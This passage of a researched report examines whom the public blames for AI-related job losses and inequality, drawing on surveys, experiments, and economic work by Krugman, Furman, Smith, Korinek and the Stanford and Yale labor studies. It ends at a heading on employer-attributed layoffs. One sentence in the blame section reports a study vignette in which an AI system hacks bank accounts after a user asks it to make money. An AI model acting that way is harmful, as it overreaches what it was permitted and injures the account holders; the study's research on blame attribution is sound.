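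Economic nationalists, by which Chaudoin and Mangini mean people who want their country to be self-sufficient, also care where production takes place. They get some satisfaction from blocking imports, whatever the effect on incomes, so they will accept the more wasteful remedy, a tariff. Because the tariff protects some jobs, they also see less need for transfers. They react differently to an American machine, because the United States exports advanced technology and limiting it would weaken an industry that makes the country less dependent on others. So they prefer to allow the machine and compensate the workers.

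Chaudoin and Mangini showed Americans a realistic news article about layoffs at a car plant. They randomly varied whether machines or other workers took the jobs, and whether these were domestic or foreign. When an American firm's machines replaced the workers, people put more weight on redistribution and less on blocking the change than they did when the jobs went abroad. People put less weight on redistribution if the machines were foreign, and more if the jobs moved to another American state instead of another country. So they reacted to whether the threat was foreign as well as to whether it was a machine.

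This weakens Wu's interpretation, because a preference for tariffs no longer shows that people have misunderstood why jobs disappear. But the experiment measured which remedies people preferred, not whom they blamed. People have also heard politicians promise tariffs for decades, while few have ever voted on a limit to automation, so a person might choose the tariff simply because it is easier to imagine.

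The model predicts that Americans will tolerate American AI and ask for a share of the money, but be much more willing to restrict AI from China. The 2026 polling is mixed. Support for cutting red tape to help American AI companies win fits the model, but most lower-wage workers' wish to stop job-destroying AI does not. An unpublished experiment by Anelli and colleagues is also evidence against the model. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that they showed workers videos of a language model doing the task the workers performed most often. The videos affected support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution.

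### Jobs and prices

In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues compared generative AI with offshoring, the movement of work to other countries. They used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a scenario to estimate how much each one affects people's judgments. Their 6,000 participants, in the United States and Canada, considered scenarios in which AI or offshoring changed prices and the number of jobs.

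In every scenario, price changes affected people's opinions at least as much as employment changes. People also preferred AI to offshoring. This preference was strongest among Democrats, while the views of Republicans and Canadians varied more.

If this is right, job losses alone may not be enough to cause a lasting backlash. If AI eliminates some office jobs but makes legal advice and insurance noticeably cheaper, many people who keep their jobs might think this a fair exchange. If the savings go to shareholders instead, or if data centers push up electricity bills, the public could turn against AI companies over both jobs and prices. Anger at AI companies over a higher electricity bill may then be the same reaction people have to prices in other contexts, rather than scapegoating.

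The finding that Democrats had the strongest preference for AI over offshoring may already be out of date. By 2026, they were less confident than Republicans that companies would develop AI responsibly. A Democrat could still prefer AI to offshoring while distrusting the companies that make it, but the finding now looks like a poor predictor of how the parties will divide. The experiment also measured what people thought of AI as an economic change, so it provides little evidence of how they would divide the blame for it.

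### Political messages and petitions

Battiston and colleagues studied what happens when a politician tells voters that AI will take their jobs. Between October 10 and November 4, 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people, 3,979 of them in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy. Most people knew little about the subject. Only 24 percent of those in the comparison group knew that chatbots work by prediction, and most overestimated the number of industrial robots in their country. But 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

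The researchers divided participants at random into four groups. One group of 3,304 read no message, and the others, with about 2,700 people each, read a statement by a fictitious politician:

- **Optimistic.** AI and automation will raise productivity and create jobs, and the politician will promote them.
- **Pessimistic.** They will worsen working conditions and reduce the number of jobs, and the politician will protect workers.
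- **Balanced.** The future is uncertain, and the politician will do both.

Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue. They then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, gave their reasons, and chose policies from a list. Finally, they could say they were willing to sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the three statements. The table shows, in percentage points, how each group differed from the people who read nothing.

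| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Gave job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (could be chance) |

Among people who read no statement, 64 percent already wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement increased support by 10.8 percentage points in Italy and 6.3 in the United States, but only 2.7 in Germany, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

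The researchers measured support for a group of policies they call constraints on big tech, which combined stronger regulation with breaking up the largest companies. All three statements, including the optimistic one, raised support for these constraints slightly and by similar amounts. Among Americans, the balanced statement had the largest effect, at 5.6 points, compared with 3.0 for the pessimistic one. If fear of job losses were turning people against technology companies, the pessimistic statement should have had the largest effect. Any mention of AI may remind people that they want the companies kept in check.

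This is modest evidence against the scapegoat prediction, and the differences between the three statements could be due to chance. The pessimistic statement was also about what the technology does to workers, not how the companies that sell it behave. Participants explained in their own words why politicians should or shouldn't intervene, and the researchers sorted their answers into eight categories, including "mistrust towards AI companies". But they merged the eight into four for the main analysis, so the results do not show whether any statement made people more distrustful of the companies.

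The paper's subtitle, which says that politicizing AI "reduces mobilization potential" (people's readiness to take political action), is too broad. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign, but the pessimistic one, which most resembles the rhetoric of the backlash, had no clear effect. Among people over 65, it raised willingness to sign by almost seven points. That result could easily be due to chance, because the researchers examined many subgroups, but it does not suggest that warnings about AI always leave voters passive.

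About 43 percent of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent of all participants did. The link to the petitions came at the end of the survey, when some people had probably lost interest. The researchers could not tell which statement the signers had read, so their conclusion about mobilization depends on what people said they would do. Among those who signed publicly, 52 percent chose the balanced petition, which supported both the technology and protection from it, while 36 percent chose the pessimistic one and 12 percent the optimistic one.

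The effects also faded. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in the policies they wanted. The experiment used a single statement from an invented politician, whereas voters in a real campaign may see the same advertisement many times. But the results suggest that opinion on AI was still loosely held in late 2024.

### Whether AI is still a minor issue

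Battiston and colleagues argue that politicians had good reason not to discuss AI, because doing so did not divide voters into loyal camps. They judged the issue's importance partly from party platforms and party leaders' Facebook posts, which rarely mentioned AI. They finished their main survey the day before the 2024 American presidential election.

This no longer describes how American politicians behave, since candidates argued openly about AI in the 2026 campaigns. It has held up better as a description of what voters care about. In Blue Rose Research's polling, AI was rising quickly in early 2026 but still ranked low among voters' concerns.

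Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment since, so it is unclear whether the same statements would have the same effects now. People in 2024 were reacting mostly to predictions. By 2026, many more had used AI at work or heard of someone who had lost a job to it, and they could associate a politician's message about AI with a party. Those changes could make opinions harder for a statement to shift, but they could also make people more willing to act. The 2024 results are still a reason to be cautious about polls, since many people can tell a researcher they are willing to act on AI and then not click on a link.

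### What people lose besides pay

Jobs give people more than income, which makes it harder to judge whether anger over lost jobs is out of proportion. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the research. Jacobs sorted workers by what they valued most about their jobs. Of those who fitted one of the categories, 33 percent valued the work for its own sake, 26 percent pay and benefits, 23 percent the company of other people, and 17 percent status. The proportions were similar for high and low earners. Americans were the most likely to put pay first, at 38 percent.

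Jacobs then asked workers how large a guaranteed income, as a share of their salary, would persuade them to quit. The offers started at 60 percent and rose in steps to 120 percent. About three-quarters said they would quit for their full salary or less, but 20 percent refused even the highest offer. Fewer people would probably refuse if the money were real. Some may also have held out for more because they expected raises, although older workers, who have fewer raises ahead of them, asked for more than young ones.

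Suppose software takes over a translator's work and she finds an office job at the same salary. She may have lost work she was good at and proud of, but statistics on income and employment would show almost no loss. Critics who count only wages and layoffs when judging whether blame is proportionate will therefore tend to find it excessive. Khosla and Amodei have offered to share AI's profits through the tax system, but money would make up for only part of what she lost.

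Only in the United Kingdom, the survey also asked whether the economic and political system is "rigged to serve the rich and powerful". Among the 1,498 British workers whom Jacobs could classify, those who thought AI was likely to replace them were no more likely than others to consider the system rigged. High earners were much less likely to think so than low earners. Workers who expected AI to damage jobs throughout their industry were more likely to think so, especially if they valued status or the work itself. In all four countries, fear for one's own job was not clearly linked to intending to vote for a right-wing or populist party.

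All of these results are correlations, as Jacobs repeatedly points out. Someone who already thinks the system is rigged will probably expect the worst of AI too. The question about a rigged system also did not mention technology companies, so a person could agree with it while thinking of banks, landlords or Parliament. The funding and Jacobs's position at a leading AI developer are reasons for caution. However, the main conclusion, that a basic income may not be enough to compensate displaced workers, does not obviously suit Google.

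### Dividing blame between machines, makers and employers

Researchers have studied how people divide blame between an AI system and the humans behind it, but mostly for accidents, crimes and unfair decisions. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people read about an AI system that hacked into bank accounts after a user asked it to make money. On average, participants gave the AI a blame score of 78 and the user a score of 45. The story did not mention the company that built the system, so participants could not blame the company.

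People seem to blame a machine less when they can blame its makers. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) asked people to judge an AI system used in hiring, along with its developer and its user. People who mentioned the developer or user when explaining their judgments tended to blame the machine less. This hints at the trade-off that scapegoating requires. But participants chose whom to mention, so the study could not establish that thinking about the developer caused the difference.

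The trade-off can also protect companies. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites an experiment based on real AI failures in which people thought worse of the AI but not of the organization, programmers or users behind it. If people reacted to layoffs in the same way, the technology would be the scapegoat and the companies would benefit. The mock-juror study compares how people divide fault with and without the option of blaming the AI. The same method would work well for studying lost jobs, because it shows where blame goes when one target is removed.

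Published experiments have varied whether a machine or a foreign worker caused a layoff, but apparently not whether responsibility lay with the AI company that sold the software, the founder who promoted it, the employer who bought it or the government that allowed it. Nor do they seem to have asked people to divide the blame for a layoff among AI companies, interest rates, tariffs and falling sales, and checked whether blaming one meant blaming the others less. An experiment could describe the same layoff to everyone but remind half of them of their rent or medical bills. If the reminder made people blame the AI company more, that would be strong evidence for Poulos's claim that people are directing anger over older hardships at AI.

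Krugman's view that executives frightened the public with their own forecasts is just as easy to test. The nearest evidence is *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024), a survey of people in the United States and Germany. Most saw automation as a major threat to employment and a cause of rising inequality. Scientific information about its likely effects on the labor market made people less worried, though the response depended on their prior beliefs. An alarming forecast from a chief executive could plausibly have the opposite effect, but nobody seems to have shown people such a forecast and measured whether they then blamed the company more for lost jobs.

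## How much of the K-shaped divergence comes from AI

Whether people blame AI companies too much for inequality depends on how much of it the companies have caused. AI clearly made rich Americans richer in 2025 and 2026. There is much less evidence that it made other Americans poorer, though some economists expect it to.

### Whether the economy is K-shaped

Spending figures mostly support the description. Saaka's *The Top 20% Are Carrying the U.S. Economy. Here's the Split* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Moody's Analytics, based on Federal Reserve data, that the top 20 percent of earners account for 59 percent of consumer spending, close to a record. That means someone in the top fifth spends, on average, almost six times as much as someone below it. PYMNTS's *Fed Data Shows Consumer Divide Growing Wider* (2026) similarly concludes from the June Beige Book, the Federal Reserve's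 summary of reports from its regional banks, that spending was holding up only because financially secure households were spending so much.

The gap may have stopped widening over the summer. Liebergen (2026), in *The spending gap between wealthy and lower-income Americans may be narrowing*, reported new data in August suggesting this, along with economists' warnings that the use of credit could be hiding the real gap. Randall (2026), in *K-shaped wealth gap pauses for first time in three years*, reported that the divide in consumers' financial health narrowed slightly in the second quarter, according to the credit bureau Equifax, but one quarter's improvement reverses little of the three years of divergence before it.

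Wages fit the K shape less well. *K-Shaped Economy* (Roberts, 2026), by an investment strategist who thinks most of the coverage is exaggerated, collects figures that point both ways. Between 2020 and late 2025, wages near the bottom of the scale (the 10th percentile) rose 9.7 percent after inflation, compared with 4.5 percent near the top (the 90th). In dollars, however, the low-paid worker gained $1.34 an hour and the high-paid worker $3.09. By these figures, the high-paid worker earned about 5 times as much as the low-paid one in 2020 and about 4.7 times as much in 2025, although the gap between them grew by $1.75 an hour. Most of the catching up happened before 2024. In 2025, real wages fell by 0.3 percent at the 10th percentile, while the median wage rose by 0.8 percent.

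The K-shaped divergence is clearest in wealth. The economist Gabriel Zucman estimates that nineteen households added $1.8 trillion to their fortunes in two years, an average of about $95 billion each, according to a New York Times essay quoted in New Savanna's *How long can democracy withstand the assault of AI?* (2026). The bottom half of households owns about 2.5 percent of the nation's wealth. Roberts says this is more than in 2015 or 2019, and about six times the low of 0.4 percent in 2011. So the poorer half's share has not been falling, although it started from almost nothing.

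The labor share is now about 60 percent of national income. It fell by just over four percentage points in the four decades after 1980. Krugman focuses more on the past 25 years, when he thinks the economy increasingly rewarded wealth over work.

### Share prices

AI has so far widened the gap most through rising share prices. Furman (2026), who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, calculates in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. He finds that the seven more than tripled in value while the rest of the market rose by about half.

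These proportions also limit how much of the stock boom AI can explain. If all public companies together were worth $100 at the start, Furman's figures imply that the seven were worth about $14 and the others $86. The seven then rose to $43 and the others to $129, a total gain of about $71. If the seven had only kept pace with the others, shareholders would still have gained $50. By this estimate, the AI companies' faster growth accounts for about 30 percent of the gain. AI's true share could be lower, because the seven have businesses unrelated to AI, or higher, because AI has also raised the value of other companies, such as those that supply data centers with power.

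The gains go mostly to people who were already wealthy, because the richest tenth of households own well over four-fifths of all household-owned stock in the US. A much smaller group has gained even more. Axios reported in May that 600 OpenAI employees had recently sold stock worth $6.6 billion, an average of $11 million each.

Some of this money reaches other people. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the AI boom. He estimates that building and equipping data centers had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026, because he assumes that three-quarters of the extra spending goes on imports. Including the stock market boom doubles the effect to 0.6 percent, because people spend more when their shares rise. As a result, unemployment is about 0.3 percentage points lower, which means roughly half a million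 fewer people are unemployed.

So the boom widens the gap in wealth and spending while slightly helping some people at the bottom find work. If AI shares crashed, the gap would narrow because the rich would be poorer. If the data center boom ended as well, the same model implies growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the following year. Furman warns that this is one model and not definitive. The model also leaves out any effect of AI on productivity, and an estimate of total employment does not show which workers gained.

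### Krugman's argument about investment

In June 2026 Krugman was somewhat less pessimistic about AI's effect on capital and labor than he had been a few months earlier, but by October he had become much more pessimistic. His new argument concerns the money spent on data centers rather than what the software can do, so it does not depend on AI replacing workers.

*AI Versus Everything Else* (Krugman, 2026) makes the first part of the argument. When unemployment is already low, a surge in borrowing by one industry raises interest rates, so other companies and homebuilders invest less. Economists call this crowding out and usually blame governments for it. Technology companies keep spending despite high rates, partly because their chips lose value so quickly that interest rates matter less than they do for a building that lasts fifty years. During the 1990s technology boom, by contrast, other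 investment rose too. Krugman attributes most of the difference to foreign investors, who financed that boom but have not, on balance, financed this one.

*Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (Krugman, 2026) compares employment at data centers with the jobs the same investment would support elsewhere. A large data center campus costs about $8.2 billion and employs between 50 and 150 people once it is running. The economy as a whole has about $700,000 of buildings and equipment for each worker, so $8.2 billion invested in other industries would support more than 10,000 jobs. The finance economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh expects the largest technology companies to spend over $10 trillion on data centers through 2032. Krugman estimates that this capital will employ about ten million fewer people than it would have in other industries.

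He expects most of those ten million people to find other work, but with fewer employers competing for them, their wages would grow more slowly and might even fall. He thinks the labor share, which was already declining, would decline faster.

Furman's figures partly support this. Private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, construction spending fell 22 percent for factories and 13 percent each for offices and warehouses. But by the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, while other investment had fallen by 0.7 percent of GDP. Even if AI caused the entire fall, each extra dollar spent on data centers displaced only a little over 50 cents of other investment, and Krugman's estimate seems to require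 closer to a full dollar.

AI probably did not cause the entire fall. Factory construction was falling from a peak that government subsidies for chips and clean energy had helped create, and demand for offices has been weak since the pandemic. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) also concludes that data centers push interest rates up, but judged in August that lower housing investment was offsetting the pressure for the time being.

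The ten million figure is also rough. Dividing $10 trillion by $700,000 gives about 14 million jobs, so Krugman presumably adjusted the result down, perhaps to account for chips that will have worn out by 2032. The figure also depends on a dollar invested elsewhere supporting jobs at the average rate, which a dollar spent on a new warehouse full of robots might not do.

The economist Noah Smith disagrees with Krugman more directly. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) responds to an earlier post in which Krugman called AI a technology "of, by and for oligarchs". Smith points out that construction employment has risen since late 2022, both in total and as a share of the workforce, despite mass deportations of construction workers. The trades needed for data centers gained the most jobs, and construction workers' real wages have risen since mid-2022. He also thinks Krugman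 ignores benefits to consumers and public finances.

Smith's evidence shows that one group of mostly non-graduate workers has done well during the boom. But the surge in data center spending began in mid-2024, so it cannot explain gains in 2022 and 2023. Construction jobs also don't refute the argument about crowding out, which Krugman published a few days after Smith wrote. Data centers can raise an electrician's pay this year and still keep a factory from being built that would have employed other people for decades.

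For now, Krugman's argument is a plausible forecast with some early evidence for its first half. Other investment has fallen, but nobody has shown that this has slowed wage growth.

### Electricity and other prices

AI can also widen the gap by raising prices. An extra $20 a month for electricity takes 0.8 percent of a $30,000 income but only 0.08 percent of a $300,000 income. Pew found in March that many people whose energy costs have risen partly blame data centers. How much AI adds to the average bill is much less certain, and it varies with where people live and how their utility divides its costs.

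There is better evidence that AI has raised other prices. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, finds that demand from data centers has sharply raised the prices of memory chips and some other goods. Software prices have also risen, perhaps because companies have added AI features. Together, these increases were large enough to raise the overall inflation rate. Krugman notes that expensive chips are also hurting makers of cars and personal computers.

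These increases are recent and followed a much larger rise in prices. Inflation peaked in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so AI cannot explain most of the loss of purchasing power that people still complain about.

### Older and larger causes

Concentrated wealth is much older than generative AI. In an essay for the Stone Center (2025), which studies inequality at the City University of New York, Krugman wrote that American wealth has become more concentrated since 1980. He cautioned that estimates of very large fortunes are unreliable and that some of the richest people hide money in tax havens. The idea that rich households drive the economy also predates generative AI. Dollars & Sense's *The Plutonomy—AI Edition—and the Coming Crisis* (2026) describes a 2005 memo in which Citigroup told investors that a wealthy minority powered the American economy and that most households' spending hardly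 mattered to it.

The earlier fall of four percentage points in the labor share is also large, equal to about $1.3 trillion a year at today's national income. Nearly all of it happened before companies could have replaced workers with chatbots. Older software, industrial robots and the market power of large technology companies may have contributed, so the technology industry may share responsibility for reasons other than AI.

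Housing and interest rates have probably done more than AI to divide households in the past five years. Mortgage rates rose from about 3 percent in 2021 to over 7 percent in 2023 as the Federal Reserve fought inflation. The monthly payment on a 30-year loan of $300,000 is about $1,265 at 3 percent and $1,996 at 7 percent, a difference of almost $8,800 a year. Homeowners with low rates kept them, while first-time buyers faced the higher ones. This divide formed before the data center boom began. If Krugman is right that AI is now the main cause of rising long-term rates, AI is widening it. But even if AI added half a percentage point to a 7 percent mortgage, the payment on the same loan would rise by only about $100 a month.

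Tariffs and taxes are harder to compare with AI. Tariffs raise the prices of goods, which take up more of a poor household's budget than a rich one's. In *What If?*, Furman uses the Federal Reserve's model to simulate the economy without the tariffs of 2025 and 2026, as he does for data centers, but he warns that other models may suit tariffs better. Taxes overlap with AI. Krugman argues that the tax law Trump signed in 2025 effectively subsidizes data centers. If he is right, Congress shares responsibility for whatever the boom does to wages.

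In *The AI Job Apocalypse Is Already Happening*, former labor secretary Reich names corporate monopoly power as a major reason profits are at a record while wages stagnate. Companies with few competitors can charge more, and their workers have fewer other employers to turn to. Reich also blames agreements that forbid workers to join a competitor. The monopoly argument also overlaps with the case against technology companies, since a federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in online search.

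### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

AI has had a small effect on wages so far, but the effect may grow. The most detailed attempt to calculate how large it could become is *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that Anthropic published in September. It sets out three scenarios but gives no probabilities for them.

The paper treats every job as a bundle of tasks. AI can help a worker with a task or take it over, in which case the payment for the task goes to the owners of capital. Only "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) are exposed, and they employ 62 percent of American workers. As AI makes their output cheaper and more plentiful, demand grows for work that AI cannot do, such as wiring a building. Wages for that work rise, but a displaced office worker may need a long time to move into it.

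The scenarios differ mainly in how far AI has spread by 2030 and how often it replaces workers. In the modest scenario, AI affects 4 percent of all tasks, and half of its use is automation. In the extreme scenario, it affects 30 percent of tasks, including about half of cognitive work. AI more than doubles productivity on those tasks, does 90 percent of them without a worker, and creates no new tasks for people.

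| Outcome in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total income of workers, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total income of capital, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Average wage in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
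| Average wage in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Suppose the economy would produce 100 in 2030 without AI, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners of capital. In the extreme scenario, it produces 132.4. With the labor share rounded to 45 percent, workers receive 59.6 and owners of capital 72.8. The economy is almost a third larger than it would be without AI, but workers as a group have gained nothing, while capital income is about 80 percent higher.

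In this extreme K, the gap between workers and shareholders would grow enormously, but the gap between professionals and manual workers could shrink. Cognitive workers would together earn 31 percent less than without AI, and other workers would gain nearly the same amount. Many lawyers and managers would fall behind, while electricians and nursing aides would get large raises.

The result depends heavily on how fast the economy can build more data centers, machines and other capital. If capital is slow to grow, its owners can charge more for it. Korinek and colleagues recalculated the extreme scenario with different assumptions about how easily capital can be added. When it is hardest to add, the economy produces 121.3 and workers receive 41.2 percent of that, or about 50. When it is easiest to add, the economy produces 143.3 and workers receive about 70. So the same AI could leave workers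 as a group a sixth worse off or a sixth better off.

In the paper, adding capital quickly helps workers, but Krugman thinks building data centers quickly hurts them because it takes money that would otherwise go to factories and houses. The paper can't settle this disagreement because it treats all capital as the same, whether it is a data center or a factory.

AI could hurt workers without being extremely capable. In one variation, AI improves and spreads only as much as in the substantial scenario, but it mostly replaces workers and creates no new tasks for them, and capital grows slowly. GDP is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, while workers' total income falls from 60 to about 55.7. Compensating cognitive workers for their losses would take 84 percent of the economy's gain.

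Anthropic sells the technology whose effects the paper describes. A forecast of enormous growth might impress investors, and a forecast in which growth could pay for every loss might reassure politicians. The paper also uses data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's own product, to estimate how many tasks AI affects. But a company that wanted only to reassure people would be unlikely to publish a scenario with 12 percent unemployment. Korinek and Jones are established academic economists, and the paper states its assumptions clearly enough for others to change them.

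Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports more specific objections from outside economists. Some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated changes that are already visible. Fortune's *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the model measures what the economy can produce but not whether anyone can afford to buy it. If millions of office workers lost their incomes, they would spend less, and other businesses would lose sales. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which could eliminate the raises that manual workers get in the model.

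### Blame compared with AI's share in the harm

AI deserves roughly the blame it gets for the recent growth of the largest fortunes. AI companies account for a large part of the rise in share prices since 2022, and their founders and early employees have gained more than almost anyone. AI deserves far less blame than it gets for high rents, the inflation of 2022 or decades of weak wage growth. Blaming it for slow wage growth in 2026 is more reasonable than that, but less clearly justified than blaming it for the largest fortunes. Krugman may be right that AI investment is contributing to slow wage growth, but Carollo and colleagues found in an analysis mostly completed in June that AI's effects on the labor market were small and mixed. How many jobs AI has already eliminated is a separate dispute.

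It is less clear whether the public makes the disproportionate accusations. Automation ranked near the bottom of the causes of inequality in Pew's 2024 survey. That does not suggest excessive blame, but opinion may have changed since.

Much of the anger is about the future, but the public's expectations look moderate. In August, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it, and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. When they entered the answers into their model, the median result was a labor share of 57.2 percent and unemployment of 4.6 percent. This is close to the substantial scenario, partly because the researchers took every assumption they had not asked about from that scenario. Fewer than a third of respondents answered all the questions needed. Still, the typical respondent did not expect the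 kind of AI that produces the extreme scenario.

Even in the substantial scenario, the labor share would fall by about four percentage points in four years, almost as much as it did in the four decades after 1980. AI would then be a leading cause of the shift from wages to profits, and the people who blamed it in 2026 would have been premature.

Governments would still share responsibility for how long the losses lasted. In the extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore cognitive workers' income and leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. They add that no country has made a transfer of that size in response to a new technology.

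## How many job losses AI has caused

By late 2026, researchers had found signs that AI was reducing hiring of young people for some office jobs, but no evidence that it had put large numbers of Americans out of work. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) put unemployment that month at 4 percent, which is low by historical standards.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

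The best-known evidence of displacement comes from the payroll records of ADP, the largest American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) revised the paper in August with data through June. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They rank occupations by how easily a language model could do the tasks involved, and divide the ranking into five groups. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group, while stock clerks and home health aides are near the least exposed end.

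Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10 percent in the other three. The researchers say that young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent below where it would be had it kept pace with the others (89 percent of its starting level instead of 110 percent). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The same calculation gave 15 percent with data through July 2025, so the gap has widened. The earlier 16 percent figure came from a different method.

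The 19 percent gap does not measure jobs destroyed. Almost half of it comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. A graduate who becomes a health aide because nobody will hire her as a programmer also widens the gap twice, since programming has one fewer worker and health care has one more.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them lost their jobs. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Layoff counts would not include this kind of displacement.

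Differences in how people use AI across occupations give some reason to think it is a cause of the fall in youth employment. The researchers used Anthropic's data on whether people hand whole tasks to its Claude model or work on them with its help. Youth employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed over tasks, but showed no such pattern where they mostly used the model for help. Interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce that difference.

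Education is the main rival explanation. Exposed jobs tend to require degrees, so anything else that hurt young graduates after 2022 would look like an effect of AI. When the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample it shrank from 19 to 6, which could be due to chance. If pandemic schooling left graduates less prepared, the smaller figures are closer to AI's true effect. But if AI is best at the knowledge universities teach, the adjustment removes part of that effect. Adjusting for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates made almost no difference.

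Another doubt is that, with the fullest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the findings monthly. Other factors probably caused the earlier part. Exposed occupations boomed compared with others during the pandemic, but they had returned to roughly their old position by November 2022, so the decline since then is more than the end of that boom.

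ADP's clients may also be unrepresentative, because they are larger than average and more of their employees work in exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the true value of the survey figure could be zero. In *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) attribute part of the discrepancy to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. They say they cannot yet tell definitively whether AI is causing the gap.

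People aged 22 to 25 held about 7 percent of the jobs in the ADP data, and 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups. If the number of young workers in those two groups had grown as fast as in the other groups, the sample would have about nine more jobs per thousand. Applied to the roughly 160 million payroll jobs in the United States, that proportion is about 1.4 million jobs. If the national gap is only a sixth as large, as the government survey suggests, the figure is closer to 240,000. Both estimates are rough and assume that AI caused the whole gap, and many of the people affected found other work. Graduates who blame AI for the shortage of entry-level programming jobs therefore have some evidence, though AI may be only one of several causes.

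### The case for stability

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, examined the whole labor market and found little change. Its main measure is the occupational mix, meaning the share of workers in each occupation. If a town goes from 50 clerks and 50 nurses to 45 clerks and 55 nurses, its mix has changed by 5 percent. The lab compares how fast the mix has changed since ChatGPT's release with how fast it changed in earlier periods, including when computers and the internet arrived. If AI were eliminating jobs on a large scale, occupations exposed to it should be shrinking and the mix should be changing unusually fast.

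Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, by researchers who worked on the study, described the labor market as broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Fortune's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* said a later report from the lab found that unemployed people from occupations highly exposed to AI were not out of work for longer than before. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the lab's October 14, 2026, update found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment. Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) gave the main alternative explanation for job seekers' difficulties, which is that sluggish demand, inflation, corporate restructuring and government actions mattered more than automation.

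The Yale and Stanford findings conflict less than they seem to. Young people in exposed occupations held only about 4 percent of the jobs in the ADP sample, so an 11 percent fall in their employment removes less than half a percent of all jobs and would barely change a measure of the entire occupational mix. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no economy-wide displacement. Across all ages, employment in their most exposed group grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample. The Yale results are strong evidence against mass displacement so far, but they do little to rule out a hiring slump among beginners.

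AI could also hold down pay without eliminating jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how people use Claude. It found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 percent lower in highly exposed occupations, with no detectable effect on employment. It estimated the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. The payroll study found nearly the reverse, with large differences in young people's employment and small ones in base pay.

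The wage losses were largest among service workers and the lowest earners, while top earners showed no significant effect, even though office professionals use AI more than most workers. Some of the measured effect may instead reflect the end of low-paid workers' rapid wage growth after the pandemic. Edlich and Slok work for Apollo, an investment firm, but the firm does not obviously benefit from a finding that AI lowers workers' pay.

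### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

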